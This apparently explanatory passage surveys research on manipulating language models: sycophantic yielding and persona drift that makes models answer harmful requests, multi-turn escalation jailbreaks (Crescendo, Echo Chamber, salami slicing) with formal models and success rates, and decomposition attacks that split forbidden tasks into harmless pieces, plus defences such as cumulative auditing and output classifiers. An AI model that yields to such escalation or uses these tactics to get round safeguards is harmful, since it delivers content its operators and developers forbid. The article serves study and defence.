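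The distinction is easier to test on questions with known answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer because a user objects without offering anything new, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after reading relevant evidence. Across four small open models, average yielding rates ranged from 17.1% to 73.6% and updating rates from 53.7% to 64.1%.

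Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to change its answer when it should. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure, its yielding rate on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating rate fell by about 50 points. Training for both goals together reduced this conflict but did not remove it.

For questions without a known answer, Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, vary evidence and pressure separately. They put the same question to a model with neither, with each alone and with both. Let Y₀₀ be the model's reported probability with neither, Y₁₀ with evidence only, Y₀₁ with pressure only and Y₁₁ with both. If both favour the same conclusion, the average effects are

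evidence = ½[(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)]

pressure = ½[(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)].

Suppose the four reports are 40%, 60%, 50% and 75%. Evidence then accounts for 22.5 points on average and pressure for 12.5. When Guo and Cui tried this on small open models, the results often depended on how they asked for the answer, so the method does not give a model one fixed score.

Neither test would catch the forty hotel notes, because every note is true and relevant. What matters there is who chose them. By Bayes' rule, reading material m should change the log-odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B by

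ln[P(m | A) / P(m | B)],

where both probabilities take account of how m was selected.

Suppose 60% of guests would praise the better of two hotels and 40% would praise the worse. A compliment from a random guest then adds ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, to the log-odds that the hotel is the better one, and forty independent compliments add about 16. Now suppose a promoter picked the forty compliments from a thousand reviews. Even the worse hotel would have about 400 to choose from, so the promoter could have found forty for either hotel. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the forty compliments should hardly change the log-odds.

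This suggests that a change in view is learning to the extent that the material justifies it, given how someone chose that material. It is manipulation when someone produces a larger change than that by exploiting pressure, irrelevant cues or the reader's ignorance of the selection. An operator can check for one-sided selection by giving a fresh copy of the model the best true material for the other side. If the copy's answer moves just as far in the opposite direction, the first shift probably came more from the selection than from the merits of the case.

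Models can take a source into account when they have reason to distrust it. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) used Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify secret enemies among them. In a preliminary test, six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, became more suspicious of a player accused by someone they trusted, and less suspicious of a player accused by someone they distrusted. A selection of true documents is harder to discount, because each document may come from a reputable source while the model cannot see who chose them.

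Based on the reading experiment, someone who controls an agent's reading list could pick genuine, unaltered books and have a fair idea of which way its views would move. This would not always work, since even Grok 4 kept most of its stated views after reading. An agent that searches for its own reading is harder to steer this way, unless the attacker can influence the search results.

### Drift away from the default character

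Long conversations can also change how a model behaves. Developers train chat models to play a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models move away from this character. They recorded the average activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token, of three open models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and behaving normally. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for normal behaviour gives a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis, called its projection, indicates how close the model is to its default character.

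The researchers then had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default during coding and writing tasks, but moved steadily away from it in conversations about emotional problems or about whether the model is conscious. In a separate test, models further from the default were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

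Most of this drift seems to depend on the user's latest message rather than on lasting effects of earlier turns. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B began by playing a broker of illegal financial information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back towards the default. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

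Coding work may not be as safe as those short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps, and asked models unrelated questions at different points. A model that would normally deny having a favourite programming language might now name Python. In one long session, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.30 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, from their scores after filler text of the same length. The change appeared early and did not build up steadily. A reminder of about 78 tokens largely reversed it, though repeating the instructions worked as well. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in a larger set of 57 sessions the five models that scored the replies disagreed even about its average direction. The change is also in manner, and does not necessarily make a model more willing to do harm.

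### Limiting movement in the activations

Lu and colleagues tested a defence called activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum for the projection. If h is the activation at one layer of the model, v the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. With τ at 5, a projection of 7 stays as it is, while a projection of 3 rises to 5. The rest of the activation does not change.

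The researchers got the best results by setting τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large sample of replies, close to the average for the default character. They applied the rule at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. The rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a role. Those jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size.

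They found no overall loss of ability on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, they had chosen the setting with the best balance between safety and ability after trying many, so the result may somewhat understate any loss. They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were awakening a conscious AI. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion.

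The defence requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only accesses a model through an API cannot add it. Lu and colleagues did not test it on frontier models or on models that reason before answering. The minimum may also need to be calibrated separately for each language, because *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English did not transfer to other languages on Qwen3-32B.

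Capping also does not protect the model's opinions, only its character. A travel assistant that reads forty selected notes and recommends the Harbour is doing an ordinary task in its usual way, so its activations may never fall below the minimum.

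## Conversations that escalate in small steps

Most of the conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw models drift were not attacks, but an attacker can also cause drift on purpose, using small requests to lead a model towards a reply it would refuse to give at the start. Suppose the travel assistant's operator forbids it to disparage any hotel. A user asks for a neutral description of the Station, then for a mention of one drawback, then for slightly sharper wording, and so on. After a dozen turns, the assistant has written a scathing review, although no single message asked for one.

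### From Crescendo to salami slicing

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind. The attack opens with an innocuous question related to the real goal, and each later message builds on the model's last answer. The conversation fills up mostly with the model's own writing, which the user can refer to as "that", as in the paper's title, without ever naming the goal. A filter that mainly examines the user's messages therefore finds little to flag. Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one.

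*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) describes Echo Chamber, an attack that relies even more on the model's own text. The first messages only hint at the subject. The model fills in what is missing, and the user then asks it to expand on parts of its reply. The researchers attribute the effect to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. On 12 harmful tasks and seven OpenAI and Google models from 2025, Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of attempts and Crescendo in 28.6%. All seven models refused direct requests for the same things. Twelve tasks is a small sample, though, and Crescendo did better on the ones about fraud.

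Many such conversations still end with a message that goes noticeably further than the rest, which a filter can catch. *The Salami Slicing Threat* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without that final jump. Every message adds a little, and none has to express the whole goal. The name comes from frauds in which someone steals a large sum through transfers that are each too small to notice.

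### Why small steps can reach any total

Zhang and colleagues explain the attack with a simple formal model. Let c be the conversation so far, p the user's next message, and r the reply that a model without safety training would give. A score H(c) measures how harmful the whole conversation is, starting from zero. The increment that the new message adds is

Δ(p, c) = H(c + p + r) − H(c).

The safeguard compares only this increment with a threshold T. The model answers when Δ(p, c) ≤ T and otherwise refuses, which adds no harm.

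The theorem also requires an opening message and a minimum step δ > 0 such that, however the conversation has gone since the opening, some next message adds more than δ but less than T to the harm. Then, for any level of harm h, some conversation exceeds h without a single refusal.

To prove this, suppose the attacker chooses such a message at every turn. The model never refuses, because each increment is below T. Each turn adds more than δ, so the total after n turns is more than nδ, which is at least h when n ≥ h/δ.

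For example, suppose the safeguard refuses any single step of 1.0 or more, steps of 0.3 are always available, and the hatchet job on the Station scores just over 5. The user can reach it in seventeen steps, which total 5.1, and each step is less than a third of the size that triggers refusal. Steps of 0.1 would also work, but the user would need 51.

A safeguard that applied the same threshold to the total would stop this conversation early. The total would reach 0.9 after three steps, and the model would refuse the fourth.

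### Whether a small step is always available

The proof depends mostly on the condition about δ, which Zhang and colleagues assume but do not measure. They describe the theorem as a conceptual framework, which seems right.

The condition is stronger than it looks because δ has to stay the same throughout the conversation. If the largest step the model accepts halves each time, from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075, there is always another step, but the total never reaches 0.6. Steps might shrink like this if a model became more likely to refuse as a conversation got worse. The condition also implies that harm can rise without limit, whereas the researchers' experiments score it from 1 to 10. An attacker with a particular goal only needs the model to keep accepting steps until the conversation reaches that goal.

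Zhang and colleagues examined a number of failed attacks. The most common reason for failure was that the original request was not really harmful. In other cases, the model meant to write the attacking messages refused to do so, or the conversation wandered off the subject, so that a step was missing and the next prepared message no longer advanced the attack.

The researchers also built an adaptive version, which reads each reply and adjusts its next message. On GPT-4o and the 520 requests in the AdvBench test set, it succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 86.9% for five messages fixed in advance. There seems to have nearly always been a suitable next message for that model and those requests.

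### Whether safeguards measure steps or totals

Zhang and colleagues tested the other assumption on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. They examined one attention head that previous research had linked to safety. An attention head determines how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. In 48 of 50 attack conversations, this head gave the most weight per token to the user's last message, excluding the opening message. They then compared the model's activations during attacks with its activations for requests it refused. Activations for refused requests formed a separate cluster. As the attack conversations escalated, their activations moved away from the cluster for ordinary requests but never entered the refusal cluster.

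This is thin evidence for a general rule. A model would be expected to attend to the message it is answering, and a result from one attention head in one old model is weak evidence about current products. The formal model also requires measuring how much harm the latest message adds to the conversation, which is different from attending to that message.

Research on Crescendo suggests that earlier turns may help the attacker. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that a model's internal representation could be closer to "benign" after a full Crescendo conversation than after a direct request for the same thing. They suggest this may be because the model detects nothing explicitly harmful at each turn, and by the last turn it has all the context it needs but still represents its output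 as benign. If so, the problem is more than the model forgetting earlier turns, because those turns make the final step look more benign than it would alone.

The most direct support for the theory comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 screen incoming messages before they reached GPT-4o. The filter cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting one overt request until it works, from 30% to 1%. It was much less effective against attacks that use a series of mild messages. Crescendo's success rate fell from 64% to 42%, and that of the five-message salami attack fell only from 87% to 84%.

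### Success rates on older and newer models

The adaptive version of the salami attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three test sets. The fixed versions, which used five or ten messages, succeeded 81.0% to 91.5% of the time. GPT-4 judged the attempts and counted one as a success if any reply in the conversation fulfilled the harmful request.

Both target models, GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), are now old. Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude models or OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models, citing policy constraints.

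Figures like these also depend heavily on the judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, rescored several older attacks and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74.2% to 64.8%. The rate for another attack based on the foot-in-the-door idea fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their turn limits, judges, model versions and stopping rules.

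Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *MT-JailBench* ran the same attacks on 21 models, with 159 harmful requests and a fixed budget. The second column of figures is for Crescendo combined with parts of another attack.

| Model | Crescendo | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 63.5% |
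| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.5% | 73.4% |

Gradual escalation succeeds much less often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, but only somewhat less often against Gemini 3 Pro. The rates for the commercial models may partly reflect filters around the models.

There seems to be no published test of the salami attack on 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from other multi-turn attacks. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured Crescendo's success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 at 10.7% with one try per request and 40.9% with ten. If every request had the same 10.7% chance on each try, ten independent tries would have succeeded about 68% of the time, so the successes must be concentrated on certain requests. An attacking model that Song and colleagues trained reached 71.0% in ten tries on AdvBench, a different set of requests.

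Cisco compared single-prompt attacks with attacks carried out over a conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. Single-prompt tests alone would therefore have made the two models look about equally safe. Reasoning may help, since the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

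Most of the evidence on how the newest models handle multi-turn conversations comes from their developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context rather than from an explicit request. These are comparisons with each model's predecessor, so they don't show how often a patient attacker would succeed.

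Tests of other kinds of jailbreak show large differences between developers. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for jailbreaks that work more than 75% of the time in some area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions are not always more robust. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), two attacks that refine or reframe a single prompt succeeded on 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for the later test, which may account for some of the increase.

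Overall, 2026 models from the more careful developers resist escalating conversations far better than GPT-4o did, but not nearly as well as they resist single requests. An attacker who can try ten times also has a much higher chance of success than the one-try rates.

### Judging the accumulated messages

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, concludes that a detector has to reason over the conversation's history. Zhang and colleagues propose a simple way to do this, Cumulative Query Auditing. The system joins each new user message to all the user's earlier ones and has a model judge the whole sequence as if it were one request. If the model finds the sequence harmful, the system refuses. Otherwise, the system answers the latest message.

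In the formal model, the total harm of a conversation is the sum of its increments. The defence assumes that this sum is close to the harm of the joined messages in an empty context:

Δ(p₁, c₀) + … + Δ(pₙ, cₙ₋₁) ≈ Δ(p₁ + … + pₙ, ∅),

where c₀ is the empty conversation. If this holds and the judge also refuses above 1.0, the user taking steps of 0.3 gets no further than 0.9. Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the defence stops every salami attack.

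In their experiment, it stopped only some. They used GPT-4o as both the target and the judge, on the 100 requests in the JailbreakBench test set.

| Attack | Success without auditing | Success with auditing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salami, five fixed messages | 87% | 48% | 44.8% |
| Salami, adaptive | 91% | 65% | 28.6% |
| Crescendo | 64% | 38% | 40.6% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 54% | 19% | 64.8% |

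According to the paper's summary, the defence constrains the salami attack by at least 44.8% and blocks at most 64.8% of other attacks. The first figure applies only to the fixed version of the salami attack, since the reduction for the adaptive version was 28.6%. The percentages are also relative, and with auditing in place the fixed attack still worked almost half the time and the adaptive one nearly two thirds of the time.

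The judge reads the user's messages without the model's replies, which is probably one of its weaknesses. In Crescendo and Echo Chamber, the replies contain most of the harmful material, and a request to expand the second paragraph looks harmless unless the judge is given that paragraph. A judge given only "one drawback" and "slightly sharper" may not detect how bad the description of the Station has become.

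Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the computation required, but it could grow quickly as a conversation gets longer. If each user message has 100 tokens, reading every message once takes 10,000 tokens over a hundred turns. Rereading all the messages so far at each turn takes 505,000, about fifty times as many. The extra computation is probably smaller in practice, because the main model has to take account of the whole conversation at every turn anyway, including its own replies, and a system can store its processing of earlier text for reuse. Each turn still needs an extra judgement before the user gets an answer.

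The evidence that the system spares innocent users is weak. The researchers turned 52 harmless requests into five-message conversations, and the system refused none of them. With a sample that small, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6%. They did not test long conversations, where a defence that adds up risk is most likely to go wrong. A crime novelist or a nurse might send a hundred messages on sensitive subjects without any bad intent. If each message added 0.02 to the total and nothing reduced it, the system would refuse the fifty-first. A sensible judge would not add up harm so mechanically, but the method needs testing on long conversations before anyone uses it on real customers.

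### Reading each answer with its conversation

Anthropic's newer classifiers also take account of the conversation, but they concentrate on the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed them, starting from an exchange classifier. As the model writes, this classifier reads the output together with the input and the preceding conversation. In an escalating conversation, it can therefore stop a dangerous answer partway, even if the last message looks mild.

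Running a separate language model over every answer is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations that the main model produces anyway and therefore costs almost nothing. It screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores, in log-odds form:

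z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Because the first stage only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse them, it can afford many false alarms.

Many harmful exchanges begin with a harmless stretch, but the probe's training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to give high harm scores to the harmless opening too, a problem that escalation makes worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could score the opening as harmless and later text as harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, to stop one odd word from triggering an alarm.

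The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Errors are unlikely to affect all users equally. In an earlier comparison, the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist who asks a long series of questions is probably more likely to be wrongly refused than the average rate suggests.

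People paid to break the system made some 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. They were looking for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, meaning a method that worked on more than five of the questions, but no method that worked on all eight. One discovery is too few to rank the system against its predecessors, since the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 on average at the rate for the previous two-stage version. Experts outside the bounty programme did find methods that worked on all the questions against that earlier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

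The two defences have never faced the same test, so their results do not show which is better against escalation.

| | Cumulative Query Auditing | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The user's messages, without the replies | The answer in progress, with the conversation before it |
| Refusals of ordinary use | 0 of 52 short conversations | 0.05% of real queries |
| Extra compute | No published figure | About 1% |
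| Result under attack | Fixed salami attack still succeeds 48% of the time | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Harms in the test | Many kinds of misuse | Weapons of mass destruction |

Anthropic's design seems clearly preferable for an operator who can use it, because it checks the text in which the harm appears and has a track record on real traffic. But its testers could use any method, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how well it handles slow escalation in particular. The classifiers also have easier subject matter, because a dangerous chemical procedure is recognisable when the model writes it down. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack's advantage over others was largest in softer, more creative categories of harm, where it is much harder to say at which sentence a text becomes unacceptable. The hatchet job on the Station is this kind of harm.

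Both defences judge one conversation at a time, so a user can reset them by opening a new one. In a gradual attack, though, this also erases the text the user has built up. To continue, the user has to paste that text back in, where a filter can check it all at once. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, and some operators also monitor patterns across accounts.

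## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

In a decomposition attack, the attacker combines the answers outside the system, so they can send each request in a new conversation or to a different model. An output filter has a chance of catching Crescendo, which still ends with the model writing something it should have refused, but in a decomposition attack the model may never write anything forbidden.

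### Three questions and a locker

Suppose a seaside town hides a treasure hunt prize in one of ten station lockers, numbered 0 to 9. Players get a leaflet with instructions to add up the arches of the old bridge, the steps to the church and the benches on the pier, then open the locker whose number is the last digit of the total. They are supposed to walk round the town and count, so the operator of a travel assistant forbids it to reveal the locker.

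A player who asks for the locker number gets a refusal. In three separate conversations, the player then asks how many arches the bridge has (7), how many steps lead up to the church (24) and how many benches are on the pier (15). The total is 46, so the prize is in locker 6.

No single answer narrows the search. A player who knows about the arches and the steps but not the benches still has ten equally likely lockers. Each answer is also the right one to give, since a parent with a pushchair needs to know about the steps and would ask in the same words. The operator's rule is about the combination of answers, which is recorded only in the player's notebook.

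Brown and colleagues describe a real example with the same structure, in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities had a model draft cover letters and answer interview questions. An honest applicant might make the same requests.

### Measuring what safe answers leak

Most harmful tasks don't divide as cleanly as the treasure hunt, and each answer reveals a little of the harmful information. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much an attacker learns from a model's answers, whether or not any single answer is forbidden. They use the term "inferential adversary" for an attacker who works out a forbidden conclusion from permitted answers.

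Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀).

Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up nearly certain. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second 0.02. In the treasure hunt, leakage is zero after the first and second answers, then rises to ln 10, or about 2.30, after the third.

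Glukhov and colleagues tested the attack on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They kept biology and chemistry questions that Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged as unsafe, and used the same filter to screen everything going into and out of the target model. A smaller model wrote the sub-questions, read the replies and answered the original question.

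With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for split questions and 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites one overt request. The filter raised an average of 0.34 flags per split attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack, with about six exchanges in each attack. Split questions also leaked more on chemistry, 0.48 to 0.32, but that difference was not statistically significant. With Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, the chemistry difference was significant.

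The researchers also asked what a defence would have to guarantee. Suppose it judges every answer alone and keeps the expected leakage of each below ε. They proved that the expected leakage from k answers is then at most

kε + D,

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another for someone who already knows the secret. If D is zero, twenty answers that leak up to 0.05 each can leak no more than 1.0 together. The treasure hunt is the opposite case. Each answer leaks nothing, so kε is zero, but anyone who knows the locker number and has counted the arches and steps can work out the last digit of the number of benches. D is therefore ln 10, and it accounts for the whole leak.

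A system can meet such a limit by withholding answers at random. If the most revealing single answer leaks 0.5 on average and the limit is 0.05, the system passes on the model's reply one time in ten and otherwise returns nothing. Innocent users who ask the same questions also get an answer one time in ten. To keep the combined leakage from a hundred answers to 0.05, the system would have to reply one time in a thousand, even with D at zero.

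The proof shows how much usefulness an assistant would have to give up to be safe, but nobody could run this defence as a product, because the provider would need to know the forbidden questions in advance and what every possible attacker already believes. A player who has already counted the arches and steps needs only the number of benches to learn everything, so to guard against such players the assistant would have to withhold all three numbers from the parent with the pushchair as well. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that the more an innocent user's question overlaps with a forbidden one, the less the assistant can tell them under this kind of defence.

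They compare this to the history of data privacy. A few ordinary attributes together could identify someone in a dataset even after the names were removed. Privacy researchers eventually turned to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the combined answers to a series of queries.

### A strong model for the hard parts and a weak one for the rest

The player can add three numbers without help, but in a harder task someone has to divide the work and assemble the results. A model that refuses the whole task won't knowingly do either. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) pointed out that many malicious tasks have a difficult part that is innocent and an easy part that is malicious. A leading model can do the difficult part, and a weaker model with poor safety training can do the rest.

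In one experiment, the task was to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, wrote a secure program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, then altered the program to add it. Together they succeeded in 42.7% of the 300 tasks. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in none by itself. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2.0% by itself, or 3.3% when it carried out both steps.

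The 3.3% result shows that dividing the task was not enough and that the attacker also needed the strong model's skill. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the programs and Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large jump. The gain also depends on the weak model. Mistral 7B could already do 24.3% of the tasks alone, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised this to 49.7%.

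When a harmful task had no obvious harmless part, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent three related but harmless tasks, which the strong model solved. The weak model then attempted the harmful task itself, using those solutions as worked examples. On 130 tasks that asked for hacking scripts, this raised Mixtral 8x7B's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%.

A perfectly aligned model can therefore contribute to harm even if it accepts only the requests it should. Testing each model alone before release will miss this risk. Test results can also become outdated without any change to the model, because someone else may release a better model to combine with it. In these experiments, attacks generally succeeded more often when either model was better.

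### How much the strong model adds

Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They define misuse uplift on a set of harmful tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak, unguarded model completes alone. If the weak model manages 25% and the attack 60%, the uplift is 35 percentage points.

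Most existing tests can't measure attacks that split a harmful task into harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker would have no reason to split them. Another test, HarmBench, contains tasks that weak models can already do. Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models get wrong and models with safeguards refuse, but that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, then filtered the results.

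| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes the candidates | 4,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all choose the same answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 in biology, plus some in cybersecurity |

An answer counts as correct if three models agreed on it. If all three made the same mistake, an attack that reproduced it would count as a success. There are only fifty biology questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. Still, ten models' scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.94 with their general ability in biology, so the questions seem to test real knowledge.

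The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. The last column gives results for two versions of the decomposition attack, a basic one and one in which a better-trained model does the splitting.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best single-prompt jailbreak | Decomposition |
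|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 45.3% / 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 41.6% / 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% / 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 52.8% / 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 79.3% / 82.0% |

GPT-5's 1.3% is far below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If the questions have four options, as WMDP's do, guessing would score 25%. Compared with that 25%, neither Crescendo nor any of the single-prompt jailbreaks gave the attacker any uplift against GPT-5, while decomposition gave 20 to 26 points.

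Both versions of decomposition beat every other method only against GPT-5, the model that resisted the other attacks best. On o3, the version with the better-trained splitter was also clearly ahead, but the basic version was not. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, splitting did worse than an ordinary jailbreak. On questions that GPT-4.1 was willing to answer, splitting lowered accuracy compared with asking directly. The attack therefore gives the attacker knowledge that the models would otherwise refuse to give, but doesn't improve their reasoning. As developers make refusals more reliable, more attackers will have a reason to use it.

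GPT-5 did not treat all of the pieces as harmless. It answered 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Some of the unanswered pieces may have warranted refusal, which would mean they were not individually benign. But the attack could still succeed with half of the pieces unanswered.

Uplift also depends on the gap between guarded and unguarded models. Qwen2.5-7B was a weak attacker even in 2025. As open models improve, r_weak rises, and an attacker may be able to do the whole task on their own computer without a guarded model.

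### Filtering the pieces one at a time

Without special training, Llama-Guard-3-8B had an AUC of only 0.60 for pieces of split questions, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues then gave the defender an advantage by training the filter on a fifth of the prompts. The same attacking model wrote all the prompts, so the filter was tested on the attacker it had been trained on. AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for pieces. Even with this training, the filter would give a random dangerous piece a lower score than a random harmless one about a quarter of the time.

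The harmless prompts in this test were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which also concern hazardous topics in biology and computing. This makes the test harder than one that uses everyday traffic, because a filter should easily tell a piece of a weapons question from a question about hotels. The prompts are closer to those a microbiology department would send, where wrongful refusals also do the most damage.

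Splitting a question into more pieces made the attack more successful and made each piece look more harmless, judging by Llama-3-8B's internal activations. The activations for the pieces were mostly close to those for questions that models answer without objection.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

Because a single piece gives little evidence of the harmful task, Brown and colleagues assess each user's requests together instead of one at a time. The simplest approach is to give a classifier the user's last few dozen requests. This works when half of an attacker's requests are harmful, but an attacker can defeat it by sending so many ordinary requests between the harmful ones that the classifier no longer receives the earlier pieces.

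Their buffer defence instead keeps the thirty requests that the trained filter scores as most suspicious, however old they are. A second model, the judge, reads these requests from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is an attacker. If it decides they are, the system refuses their further requests. Unrelated chatter can't push part of a harmful task out of the buffer unless the filter scores the chatter as more suspicious.

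The quality of the judge made a large difference. The buffer raised Llama-3-70B's AUC by 0.15, to 0.86, but raised the trained Llama-Guard-3-8B's only from 0.76 to 0.79. Recognising a single bad request seems to be a different skill from working out what thirty mild ones have in common, and the larger general model was better at the second.

Precision, the share of flagged users who really are attackers, still fell when harmful requests made up a small part of an attacker's traffic. Suppose the filter gives high scores to every harmful piece and to 5% of innocent requests, and each user has sent 400 requests. If half of an attacker's requests are harmful, they fill nearly all of the thirty places on the attacker's list. If one in a hundred is harmful, the list has four harmful pieces and about twenty high-scoring innocent requests. An innocent user's list also has about twenty. The judge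 then has only four entries by which to tell the two users apart, and none of them is clear evidence of an attack. If it is strict enough to catch the attacker, it will also flag many innocent people.

The method at least makes the attack slower and more expensive, since the attacker has to pay for the padding. But an attacker with several accounts can divide the evidence among them.

### Agents that carry out the pieces

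The player in the treasure hunt only collects information. An agent can also act, so an attacker could have it carry out a harmful job in small steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests this with DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 tasks set in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage. Nearly half involve tampering with audit records or committing financial crime.

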